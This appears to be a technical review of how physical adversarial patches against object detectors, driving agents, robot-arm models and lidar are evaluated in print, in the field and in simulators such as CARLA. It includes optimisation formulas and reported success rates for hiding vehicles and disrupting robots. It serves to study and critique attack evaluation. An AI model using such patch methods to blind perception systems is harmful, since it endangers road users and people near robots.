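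Duller colours can make a patch stronger or weaker, depending on the model it attacks. The same team optimised patches for the measured colours and for the original palette, then tested both in simulated aerial images on models that label every pixel. Limiting the patch to printable colours raised the average success rate from 0.655 to 0.775 on one model, DeepLabv3-R101, and lowered it from 0.553 to 0.434 on another, CLIPSeg. In a test on a third model, three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and chroma gave success rates of 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. The average colour error is therefore a poor guide to how much an attack will weaken, because which colours change matters more.

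In tests of *GRAPHITE* (2020), an attack on road-sign classifiers, pure blue in the patch file looked very different on the photographed sign. The researchers suspected that this accounted for much of the drop in performance. They simulated lighting with gamma correction, which brightens or darkens pixel values along a curve. This could not reproduce the colour change because gamma correction leaves values of 0 and 255 unchanged, so pure blue (0, 0, 255) stays the same in any simulated light.

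Researchers disagree about whether printing or photography weakens adversarial attacks more. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, call printing the major obstacle. They made faint changes to six whole pictures instead of using patches, printed them on an office laser printer and photographed them with an iPhone. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) tested printed patches on "paper dolls", which were printed photographs of people. The patches did worse than in digital tests, and because the printouts looked faithful, the paper attributes the loss mainly to camera processing, pixelation and compression. Neither experiment settles the question, because all the physical results involved both a printer and a camera.

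Xu and colleagues' results do contain a clear warning for benchmarks. They compared an ordinary digital attack with one that printed and photographed the pictures at every step and used the photographs to guide the next change. With changes of at most 4 brightness steps out of 255, the classifier got these numbers of pictures right:

| Attack | Digital test | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
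| Optimised digitally | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Optimised through prints and photographs | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The first attack was stronger than the second in the digital test but weaker in the physical test. Six pictures is a very small sample, but the same reversal appeared with limits of 8 and 16 steps. It also makes sense, because each attack did best in the conditions under which it was developed.

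Changing the camera can also change the recorded pattern. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports that several image signal processors (ISPs) turned the same altered raw image into pictures with distinctly different colour disturbances. Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), argue that earlier attacks overlooked the camera's effect. They optimised patches against a neural network that imitates an ISP and adjusts its settings to weaken the attack. They report that the resulting patches hid people from detection in images taken with two cameras and four smartphones. A physical trial with one camera can't show whether its result depends on that camera.

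### Replacing paper with a screen

Physical trials with people are hard to repeat exactly because poses and patch positions vary between trials. When Bagley and colleagues tested two patches on people, they could only roughly reproduce each pose, so they did not compare the scores frame by frame. Their laboratory protocol avoids this problem by using patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures.

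The team filmed six figures, including from angles of up to 20° above and below. For each frame they took the detector's highest score, then averaged these scores for each patch. They also filmed a blank black screen and a patch of random noise. These controls are essential because the detector's score fell with distance even without an adversarial patch, so a low score at 9 metres may only mean that the figure was hard to see.

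The protocol's results give some support to the digital ranking. In software, even the weaker of the two new patches lowered YOLO v2's average precision more than an older patch did (to 22.23, against 24.97). On the screen, the new patches also tended to beat the older one at most distances and angles. This comparison covers only three patches, tested in a single laboratory.

However, a screen behaves differently from paper when the light changes. Paper only reflects light, while a screen mostly emits its own. In the notation used earlier, the light reaching the camera is

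$$L_{\text{paper}}=R\,E\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{screen}}=S+r\,E$$

where S is the light the screen emits and r is the small share of room light it reflects. If the room light E halves, everything on the paper becomes half as bright, but the screen hardly changes and seems to glow. Under a red lamp, white paper turns red and a white area on the screen stays nearly white. In strong sunlight, reflections can wash out the screen's dark areas while a matt print keeps its contrast.

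Bagley and colleagues also left out the non-printability score, because a screen has no inks. In their digital test, removing it from the older patch weakened the attack, with average precision rising from 24.97 to 44.60. By contrast, *GRAPHITE* reports that adding the score often made good attacks hard to find. A tester who removes the score for a screen trial is therefore testing different patches from those an attacker would print.

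Screen colours can also shift when the camera views them from the side, the refresh cycle can leave bands in a short exposure, and a screen can't bend like a shirt. The protocol is well suited to comparing patterns under fixed light, but it can't validate a relighting formula such as REAP's, because the light falling on the screen does not control how bright the patch looks.

### Measuring a colour model before using it

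Measuring colours takes less work than running a field trial. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), researchers printed a palette of 512 colours, photographed it and trained a small neural network to convert each colour in the digital file to its photographed version. The converted image of an adversarial sticker was closer to a photograph of the real sticker than the original file was. *TRAP* (2026) describes the same approach with a printed colour board and reports a closer visual match.

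A map of this kind can correct each colour separately, but it converts a colour the same way whatever surrounds it, so it cannot reproduce blur or sharpening. It applies only to the printer, paper, lamp and camera used for the measurements. A benchmark designer should photograph the chart under several lamps and with more than one camera, and test the map on colours left out of the fitting. The chart should include plenty of saturated colours, especially blues, and some squares as small as the details in a real patch.

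Tests should report colour error separately for each colour. *DOEPatch* (2023) compares the distribution of hues in a patch file with that of the patch printed on a T-shirt. The two distributions can match even if red areas have turned blue and blue areas red, so this check could miss a serious error. Photographs at increasing exposures would show when the patch starts to clip, and repeated photographs of an unchanged print would show how much of the difference is noise.

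Colour errors matter to a benchmark only if they change the detector's output, so the designer also has to run the detector. A useful comparison would put four versions of a patch in the same scene: the original file, a scan of the print pasted in digitally, the colour model's output, and the print, photographed in place. A plain patch of the same size would be the control. In Biton and colleagues' YOLOv3 test, average confidence was 0.55 with the pasted file and 0.88 with the print. If a pasted scan had given 0.70, printing would account for 0.15 of the 0.33 difference, and light and the camera for most of the rest.

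The colour model passes if its version of a patch and the photographed print give the same detections under each lamp and at each distance. The test should include some patches optimised through photographs, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because a digital test is most likely to underrate those.

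## Patches seen from the air

In most laboratory tests, the camera is within a few metres of the patch. From an aircraft or a satellite, a whole car may fill only a few pixels. In xView, a public collection of satellite photographs, each pixel spans 30 cm, so a car 4.5 metres long measures about 15 by 6 pixels, and a sheet of paper 1.2 metres wide on its roof is 4 pixels across.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* expresses the loss of detail as the number of patch pixels that fall within the width of one image pixel:

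$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

R is the patch's width in pixels, s is its printed width, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. A 256-pixel patch printed 2 metres wide and seen at 5.6 cm per pixel has a ρ of about 7, meaning the camera blends roughly 7 by 7 patch pixels into each image pixel. The detector therefore receives a coarse pattern about 36 pixels wide.

In the same paper's simulated images, a roof patch fooled a pixel-labelling model in 69.1% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10° of vertical to zero beyond 60°. Time of day mattered less, with rates between 10.8% and 17.4%. These figures come from three test vehicles in one simulator.

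Satellites also photograph the ground through the whole atmosphere, where haze lowers contrast, and in different seasons and light. The physical trials described here used cameras no more than about 120 metres up, where haze matters little on a clear day, so they are weak evidence about patches in satellite images.

### A desert trial in which no patch worked

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it (*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, 2022). They recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres) and all but one in 1080p. They fixed some patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. The main prints were 4-foot squares of matt paper, and the team also tried smaller sheets and fabric.

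The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a design that was already old in 2022. One was trained only on COCO's everyday photographs. The other three were trained further, one each on xView, COWC (cars photographed from aircraft, at 15 cm per pixel) and OATML (drone pictures of a military vehicle in the desert). For each version, the team used Robust DPatch to make a small patch of 160 by 160 pixels and a large one of 320 by 320. This attack tends to fill the patch with false detections and can also suppress real ones nearby.

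The digital attacks worked. These are the mAP scores, with patches of random pixels as a control:

| Further training | No patch | Small, random | Small, optimised | Large, random | Large, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COWC | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| OATML | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The version without further training scored 0.00 even on clean images, so it had no accuracy to lose, and the xView version had very little. Nearly all the damage in the OATML row came from phantom boxes, although the row looks like the result of a successful hiding attack. With the large patch, average recall, the share of real vehicles found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. On COWC, the large patch did hide vehicles, cutting recall from 0.62 to 0.01.

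Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in the desert videos in which a printed patch worked as intended. They do not report how many frames they examined, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the success rate.

The team ran three checks for a mistake in the set-up. Phone close-ups of the printed patches produced many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. A digital patch also worked on a desert image, so the scenery was not the problem. But when the team photographed the Jeep with several patches attached, the patches had no visible effect, even in phone photos taken from the ground.

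Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main problem was scale. At xView's resolution, a patch 160 pixels wide covers 48 metres of ground, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. From 400 feet, that sheet would be only about a dozen pixels wide in a 1080p frame shot with a typical wide drone lens. Only one of the eight patches was randomly resized during optimisation, to between half and twice its original size, so it never appeared less than 80 pixels wide. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

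The result is convincing for these patches, but they were badly matched to the task, so it does not show that a patch made for the right size would fail.

### Three placements around a car

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares three placements: a sheet on the roof, strips around three sides of the car, and strips along its left and right sides only. The roof sheet measures 1,189 by 841 mm and each strip 3,200 by 200 mm. The detector is YOLOv3, a 2018 model, further trained on COWC.

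Woo and Lee credit their table of printed results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and all 11 numbers are identical. Their digital results are new, so the comparison is between new digital patches and prints of earlier ones. However, the digital order is the same in both papers, and Du and colleagues had already found that the surrounding patch did better digitally and the roof patch did better in print.

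Both papers measure the objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object. The digital measure is the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), and the physical one is the objectness score ratio (OSR):

$$\text{AORR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_k-\hat{s}_k}{s_k},\qquad \text{OSR}=\frac{\text{mean score in frames with the patch}}{\text{mean score in frames without it}}$$

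Here s_k is the score of car k in a clean image, ŝ_k is its score after software adds the patch to that image, and K is the number of cars detected. A strong attack has a high AORR but a low OSR.

Subtracting OSR from 1 gives a reduction, but it still isn't comparable with AORR. Suppose one car scores 0.90 with and without a patch, while another falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The individual reductions are 0% and 90%, so the AORR is 45%. The average score falls from 0.70 to 0.475, so the OSR is 0.68, a reduction of 32%. The two measures differ by 13 points on the same four scores, with no printing involved. They also cover different cars, and AORR compares the same image with and without a patch, while OSR compares separate videos. The difference between them therefore can't show how much of the attack was lost in printing.

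These are Woo and Lee's digital results on clear images, for patches made without simulated weather:

| Placement | AORR, optimised | AORR, random pixels | mAP, optimised | mAP, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 29.06% | 5.98% | 20.01% |
| Around the car | 85.51% | 20.65% | 7.46% | 27.28% |
| Two sides | 67.43% | 15.66% | 10.85% | 39.65% |

The surrounding patch is the strongest by AORR, but the roof patch is slightly stronger by mAP, where the clean score was 56.22%. The reversal between digital and physical tests therefore appears with only one of the two digital measures.

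The random patches also lowered mAP substantially. On the roof, one lowered it by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but the random roof patch produced about 70% of it without optimisation. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* reports a similar effect in simulation, where an ordinary, unoptimised marking of the same size accounted for 38% to 92% of the success rate of the patch in printable colours, depending on the detector.

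### How far the printed results support the reversal

Du and colleagues filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. These are the average OSRs, where a lower value means a stronger attack:

| Scene | Car | Light and motion | Roof patch | Surrounding patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Sun, parked | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street | White | Sun, parked | 0.285 | 0.748 |
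| Street | Grey | Shade, parked | 0.255 | Not tested |
| Street | White | Shade, parked | 0.197 | Not tested |
| Street | Grey | Both, moving | 0.343 | Not tested |
| Street | White | Both, moving | 0.286 | Not tested |
| Car park | Grey | Sun, parked | 0.509 | Not tested |
| Car park | White | Sun, parked | 0.746 | Not tested |
| Car park | Blue | Shade, parked | 0.208 | Not tested |

Woo and Lee's headline range for the roof patch, 0.197 to 0.343, covers only the street. In the car park, the roof patch on the white car did no better than the surrounding patch did in the street.

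Only two comparisons support the reversal, one for each car parked in the sun. The roof patch did better in both, but if the placements were equally good, that would still happen one time in four. The 4,699 street frames with patches add little, since they amount to about three minutes of video at 25 frames per second, and the baseline without patches lasts 21 seconds. For the white car, the roof patch's OSR differed by 0.46 between the street and the car park, as much as the two placements differed in the street. Each scene had its own patch, camera and height, any of which could have caused that difference.

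In this trial, the two tests ranked the placements differently on one street, which doesn't establish that roof patches are generally better in print. Du and colleagues report no printed control. A plain sheet on the roof might also have lowered the scores substantially. The strips leave the car uncovered, so that effect might contribute less to their results.

Woo and Lee offer a reasonable explanation for the reversal, which is that the roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while the surrounding patch's effect depends on its position relative to the car. Software places the strips precisely every time, but a person may lay them slightly too far out or at an angle. From a balcony, the car's body can also hide part of a strip on the far side. At COWC's resolution, a strip 200 mm wide is little more than one pixel across, while the roof sheet is about 8 by 6 pixels. Nobody has tested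 these explanations by moving the strips a measured distance and filming them again.

Other studies suggest that the shape of the surrounding patch matters. In trials with scale models, *CBA* (2023) reports strong attacks using printed backgrounds that leave the target uncovered. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) starts from the observation that background patterns work better when they are larger and closer to the target. Thin strips may therefore be a poor test of background attacks in general.

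### Simulated weather

Both teams also made patches using simulated weather. In Woo and Lee's version, software gives each training image one of seven equally likely treatments: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change.

Weather training made the patches weaker by AORR in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons, which cover three placements tested on clear and weather-altered images. On clear images, for example, the roof patch's AORR fell from 72.59% to 53.76%. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in all four of their comparisons. By mAP, however, weather training made the patches stronger in all of Woo and Lee's six comparisons. On clear images, the surrounding patch lowered mAP to 4.93% with weather training and to 7.46% without it.

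The two measures can disagree because AORR averages the drop in objectness scores, while the other depends on how many cars still score above the detection threshold. An attack that lowers every car's score from 0.9 to 0.4 has an AORR of 56% and hides all the cars at a threshold of 0.5. Another that cuts the scores of four cars in five to zero and leaves the fifth unchanged has an AORR of 80%, but the detector still finds the fifth car. Training did not optimise AORR either, because the loss uses only the highest objectness score in each image. Woo and Lee's results support only the claim that weather augmentation did not reliably help, which is weaker than their conclusion that it is unnecessary.

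Du and colleagues printed only patches made without simulated weather, so there is no physical evidence on this question. The simulated weather is also not based on measurements. Du and colleagues used Automold, a tool for altering road photographs. In Woo and Lee's settings, darkening multiplies an image's lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the darkened images keep less than a tenth of their lightness. Fog consists of translucent white circles. Optimising a patch on such images may weaken it in ordinary daylight without making it any stronger in real fog. Photographing a printed colour chart from the air in different weather would supply the missing measurements.

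### Why one trial failed and the other succeeded

The desert and street trials differed in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

| Condition | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
| Camera height | Mostly 122 metres | 40 or 60 metres |
| Images used to make the patch | Public datasets | Photographs of the test scene |
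| Patch size during optimisation | Up to 40 times the printed width or more | Roughly the printed size |
| Random changes during optimisation | Resizing, for one patch only | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise |
| Evidence of success | False or missing detections | A lower objectness score |

Du and colleagues gave the attacker a large advantage by using hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park. Their measure was also more sensitive than the one Hartnett and colleagues used. If a car scores 0.90 without a patch, an OSR of 0.746 means it scores about 0.67 with one, which counts as a weaker detection. Hartnett and colleagues would have recorded the same attack as a failure because the car was still detected.

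Patch size is the most likely cause of the different results, but confirming this would take a trial that varies only patch size. Camera height isn't a substitute for size, because a longer lens or sharper sensor can capture the patch in more pixels from the same height.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* treats the desert trial and Woo and Lee's paper as two independent studies whose results point the same way as its own physical trial, in which none of 21 attacks succeeded. But Woo and Lee's printed results come from Du and colleagues, whose patches lowered scores by 25% to 80%, so of the two, only the desert trial was a complete failure.

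The 21 attacks used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed at distances scaled to match flight. The detector was RetinaNet, which the patch had fooled in only 5.1% of simulated cases. At that rate, 21 independent attacks would all fail about one time in three, even if printing did not weaken the patch. The paper left the closest camera position out of the count because it corresponded to a lower height than any in the simulation. The session's one success came from that position.

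## Fully simulated scenes

The desert and street trials differed in so many conditions that nobody can say for certain why only one failed. In a simulator, a tester can change one condition and keep the rest the same. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, generates streets, vehicles, pedestrians, weather and light with Unreal Engine, software developed for video games.

### What a simulator can vary

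A test in CARLA can cover far more conditions than a field trial. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 80 places on several CARLA maps, four kinds of light, eight distances from 5 to 40 metres, six elevation angles and 36 directions around a car. Rendering every combination for the 20 places they kept for testing would give 138,240 images. Photographing that many real set-ups, at one per minute day and night, would take 96 days.

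Testers can also simulate a car approaching a patch under different conditions. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) presents an attack on models that estimate distance using two cameras. A simulated car drove towards a patch, from 10 metres away to 2, and recorded about 170 pairs of images per scene. In a suburban scene, the researchers varied seven factors, including light, rain and fog, with four settings for each.

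A simulator can also show how a patch affects the whole car. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tests both the detector alone and the full driving system, using patches on pedestrians' T-shirts in CARLA because a real trial would be costly and could endanger people. In the system-level tests, each driving decision affects the camera's next images. If a patch makes the car brake, the car spends longer in front of the patch. Recorded video can't reproduce this because the car's movement is already fixed.

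In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested patches on three complete driving programs, or agents, from a public CARLA competition. The attacker had full access to the agent's camera model but not to its other parts. Patches meant to stop the car often worked on several agents, while patches meant to steer it out of its lane needed more tailoring to each agent.

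Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, have a rule that can block a steering attack. The camera model predicts points for the car to drive through, and a controller turns these into steering and speed. If the points lead too far from the next GPS target, the agent ignores them and steers towards the target. A patch can therefore fool the model without moving the car out of its lane. The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and Wong and colleagues know of no real vehicle that uses them, so the results are weak evidence about cars on the road today.

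### What the simulated world leaves out

Designers build CARLA's streets by hand, and Yuan and Zhang point out that these streets may not match any real site. CARLA also offers a limited choice of streets. For *ALLUDE*, a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) needed ten scenes from CARLA's ten towns. Two towns were missing from the open-source release, two others were near-duplicates, and one resembled a less detailed Town 10. The team took five of the ten scenes from Town 10. A large set of CARLA images may therefore show only a few streets under many conditions.

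A simulated patch takes its colours straight from the file, without a printer, and the simulator's formulas determine how light affects them. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daytime lighting bleaches patches, so they altered the colours during optimisation to allow for it. A patch prepared for CARLA's lighting may work less well in real sunlight, which could bleach a print by a different amount or in a different way. Photographs of a print in sunlight would show how realistic the simulated bleaching is.

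Simulated scenes can have the same circularity as pasted patches. Liu and colleagues used CARLA both for the images on which they optimised their car textures and for their simulated tests. Using different places for optimisation and testing shows that a texture works in new surroundings, but a texture that exploits a quirk of the simulator's lighting would still score well.

Some testers paste the patch over a green placeholder in the finished frames, as the Armory videos allow, instead of placing it in the simulated world. Phute and colleagues warn that an error of a few pixels can change the patch's appearance from one frame to the next, and that the pasted pattern doesn't respond properly to the scene's light. They say this makes attacks look stronger than they are, but they don't measure the effect.

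### How ALLUDE optimises a texture

ALLUDE changes the object's texture, the flat image that a renderer wraps around a three-dimensional shape. As with REAP's patches, the optimisation needs gradients. Unreal Engine can't provide them, so ALLUDE pairs it with Mitsuba 3, a differentiable renderer:

1. Mitsuba renders a batch of frames with the current texture.
2. The detector processes the frames, and the software calculates the loss.
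3. The software traces the loss back through the detector and the renderer to every pixel of the texture.
4. An optimiser changes the texture, and Unreal Engine imports the new version.

With projected gradient descent, one of ALLUDE's four optimisers, the update is

$$T_{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(T_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_T L)\big)$$

T is the texture, L is the loss the attacker wants to raise, and α is the step size, here 16/255. Π keeps each value within ε of the original texture, where ε is 128/255, about half the full range. A texture pixel that starts at 0.30 can therefore rise to about 0.80.

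The gradients come from Mitsuba and the weather from Unreal Engine. Phute and colleagues acknowledge that renderers such as Mitsuba don't support complex weather, so the gradients may not fully account for rain or fog.

ALLUDE recolours the whole surface of most objects, but only the clothes of pedestrians and the face of stop signs. Its results therefore apply more to camouflage than to small patches, which cover much less area.

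### What ALLUDE found

ALLUDE offers ten objects, nine kinds of weather and light, five camera paths, four optimisers and three detectors (YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and DETR), which makes 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of them, using each option about equally often. They excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. They counted an attack as a success if it lowered mAP, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, to below 0.5. Attacks succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 combinations (46.5%).

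Attack success depended most on the type of object. Attacks succeeded in all 8 combinations for traffic lights and 8 of 10 for buses, but in only 3 of 10 for stop signs, 1 of 10 for pedestrians and none of 10 for fire hydrants. However, each object appeared in only one scene, so the background may explain some of the difference. Attacks also succeeded more often with a fixed, raised camera (78%) than with a camera flying past (20%).

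Weather had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Each kind of weather had only about ten combinations. The attacker also optimised each texture for the weather in which it was tested, whereas a printed design has to work in any weather.

Phute and colleagues therefore ran a second test with fixed textures on a simulated Audi. They compared their own texture, made for DETR, with three published ones made for older detectors (CAMOU, RAUCA and FCA), and they included random noise as a control. These are some of the mAP scores on DETR:

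| Condition | Ordinary paint | Random noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon, fixed camera | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk, fixed camera | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night, fixed camera | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain, fixed camera | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noon, flying past | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
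| Noon, close circle | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Noon, wide circle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

ALLUDE's texture scored 0.00 in all nine weather and lighting conditions, which the paper calls weather-invariant suppression. But random noise scored 0.10 or less in five of the nine, so in those conditions almost any busy pattern might have hidden the car. The benefit of optimisation is clear only at noon, in light rain and in two of the three levels of fog.

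With a moving camera, ALLUDE's texture did no better than noise on any of the three paths, and only RAUCA beat noise on all of them. Phute and colleagues had optimised their texture for one fixed view at noon, so its poor performance from other sides is unsurprising. The weather tests kept that same view, which favoured their texture.

Phute and colleagues report no test with a printed or painted object. They found RAUCA strongest and CAMOU weakest, as in an earlier study, and take this as a sign that their rendering preserves the relative strength of attacks. This is weak evidence because it rests on only three textures. A more useful check would be to wrap a model car in the random pattern and photograph it at noon and at dusk. If a detector still found the car at dusk, the simulated score of 0.10 would be misleading.

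### AdvAD on images, in CARLA and in print

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their patch attack, AdvAD, digitally, in the CARLA simulator and in print. They optimised each patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, and claim that the patches transfer well to other detectors and from digital images to the physical world.

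Only the digital test has numbers. The team pasted a patch onto the centre of each object in COCO photographs and measured mAP, in per cent:

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| AdvPatch, an older attack | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| AdvAD | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

These scores are evidence that the patches transfer between detectors. The AdvAD patch was made without SSD, yet SSD scored 20 points lower with it than with a plain white patch. Patches made without YOLOv5 or without Faster R-CNN also lowered the omitted detector's score much more than plain patches did. AdvAD's lead over AdvPatch is less impressive, since Zhu and colleagues made the AdvPatch patch using only YOLOv5, while the AdvAD patch was made using Faster R-CNN as well. On a second set of photographs, PASCAL VOC, AdvPatch was slightly more effective against YOLOv5.

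For the CARLA test, the team put patches on the backs and sides of trucks and published example images. The paper says AdvAD caused a larger drop in mAP in this test but gives no mAP values. For the physical test, it shows photographs of printed patches indoors and outdoors and reports "high attack success rates" without giving a rate, the number of frames or a result for a plain printed patch.

The pictures show that the printed patch coincided with detection errors in some views, but not how often it worked, whether it outperformed other printed attacks, or whether results in CARLA predicted its success. No measurements therefore support the claim of strong transfer from digital to physical tests.

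### Patches that disrupt robot arms

Researchers have also tested patches on vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, measured how often the robot completed its task, so a lower rate means a stronger attack. They used LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks each, and ran each task ten times. The patch covered about 5% of the image.

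Without a patch, the model OpenVLA-oft-w completed 98.25% of the tasks. A patch made on a related model trained in simulation cut this to 5.75%, while one made on a model trained with recordings of real robots cut it only to 40.25%. In a separate white-box test on another model, a patch of random noise lowered the average completion rate from 76.5% to 71.7%, so covering part of the view explains little of such large drops.

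Lu and colleagues label the 40.25% result "physical", but it appears to come from the simulator too. The table covers LIBERO tasks, and its success rates without a patch are identical in the simulated and "physical" columns for every task family. The 34.5-point gap therefore seems to measure how much worse a patch works in simulation when the attacker makes it from real recordings.

The team gives two reasons for the gap. Real scenes contain more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, which makes a patch harder to optimise. A real robot also smooths its movements and has some mechanical leeway, so it can partly compensate for bad decisions. The first reason could explain the numbers, but if the tests ran in LIBERO, the second can't, because no real arm was moving.

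The trial with a real arm showed no such loss. Lu and colleagues tried three tasks, apparently three times each, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. If those were nine independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as low as 72% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval). They report no success rate for the arm without a patch and no test with a plain patch.

The appendix doesn't name the model controlling the arm either, although the choice of model made a large difference in simulation. On π0, which has a different design, the simulation-trained patch lowered the success rate only from 92% to 86%. The arm trial shows that the attack can work outside the simulator, but it is too small to measure how well the simulator predicts failures.

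### Why lidar may be easier to simulate

Simulation fares better in work on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and records a cloud of points. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, designed objects that sit on a car's roof and hide the car from a lidar detector. The attacker starts with a slightly flattened sphere and changes its shape. Software then calculates where each laser ray would hit the object and adds those points to a scan.

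Cheng and colleagues define attack success as the fall in the detector's precision divided by its original precision. They made the shapes using KITTI, a set of real street scans, and tested them both on KITTI and on simulated CARLA scans. These are the results for four detectors:

| Detector | KITTI: plain sphere | KITTI: optimised | CARLA: plain sphere | CARLA: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
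| PointRCNN | 15.34% | 37.30% | 48.28% | 61.90% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.50% | 30.69% | 41.21% | 40.54% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.16% | 29.83% | 32.01% | 31.86% |
| SECOND | 9.62% | 17.15% | 46.98% | 45.97% |

The optimised shape beat the sphere on every detector on KITTI, but it was slightly worse than the sphere on three of the four in CARLA's simulated scans. The results differed even though software had added the object in both cases. Different labels may contribute, because the team produced the CARLA boxes from each detector's own output on clean scans.

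For their single, small physical demonstration, Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed an object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real lidar. They say the attack worked but report no success rate. They left physical tests out of their formal protocol because these are complex, costly and hard to standardise. They conclude that simulation can be "an effective proxy for physical feasibility". The demonstration supports this in a narrow sense, since they could build the simulated shape and it worked in one real set-up. It doesn't show that simulated success rates match real ones.

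Lidar should still be easier to simulate than a colour camera. It supplies its own light, so dusk, shadows and coloured lamps affect it much less. The position of each point depends mainly on the shape of the surface, and calculating where a ray meets a surface is simple geometry. An error of a few millimetres in the printed shape would also hardly change the scan, because the simulated scanner's beams are about 0.4° apart vertically, which is 14 cm at a distance of 20 metres.

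Cheng and colleagues simplified the task further by setting reflectivity, the strength of each returning pulse, to zero for every point. Real lidar records reflectivity, which depends on the material and varies between sensors. Removing it let the team study shape alone. But a printed patch is flat and works entirely through its colours, so success with lidar shapes is little evidence that a simulator can predict a printed patch's effect.

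## AdvScene and the reconstruction of real scenes

AdvScene, developed by Yuan and Zhang, builds its scenes from photographs of a real place, whereas a simulator's streets may not match any real site. The tester photographs an object from many sides, and software turns the pictures into a three-dimensional model and attaches a patch to it. As in a simulator, the tester can then move the camera freely, including to positions where nobody took a photograph.

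In a test against printed patches, AdvScene's average predicted success rate was within one percentage point of the physical rate. Within 3 metres, its predictions were also close at each range of distance and angle. Beyond 3 metres they were much too high, which the average does not show.

### How photographs become a scene

AdvScene uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. The model is a cloud of soft-edged, partly transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians, with one to five million in each scene they tested. Each Gaussian has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. The software builds the cloud in stages:

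1. It finds points that appear in several photographs and works out where the points and the cameras were.
2. It places a Gaussian at each point.
3. It renders the scene from the position of one of the photographs and compares the two images.
4. It adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference, adding more where detail is missing and removing some that it doesn't need.
5. It repeats the comparison and adjustment up to 30,000 times, which took 35 to 45 minutes per scene in 2023.

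To find the colour C of a pixel, the renderer blends the Gaussians that overlap it, starting with the nearest:

$$C=\sum_{i} c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here c_i is the colour of the i-th Gaussian from the camera and α_i is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose the nearest Gaussian has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.6, and the one behind it has a brightness of 0.2 and is fully opaque. The pixel's brightness is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

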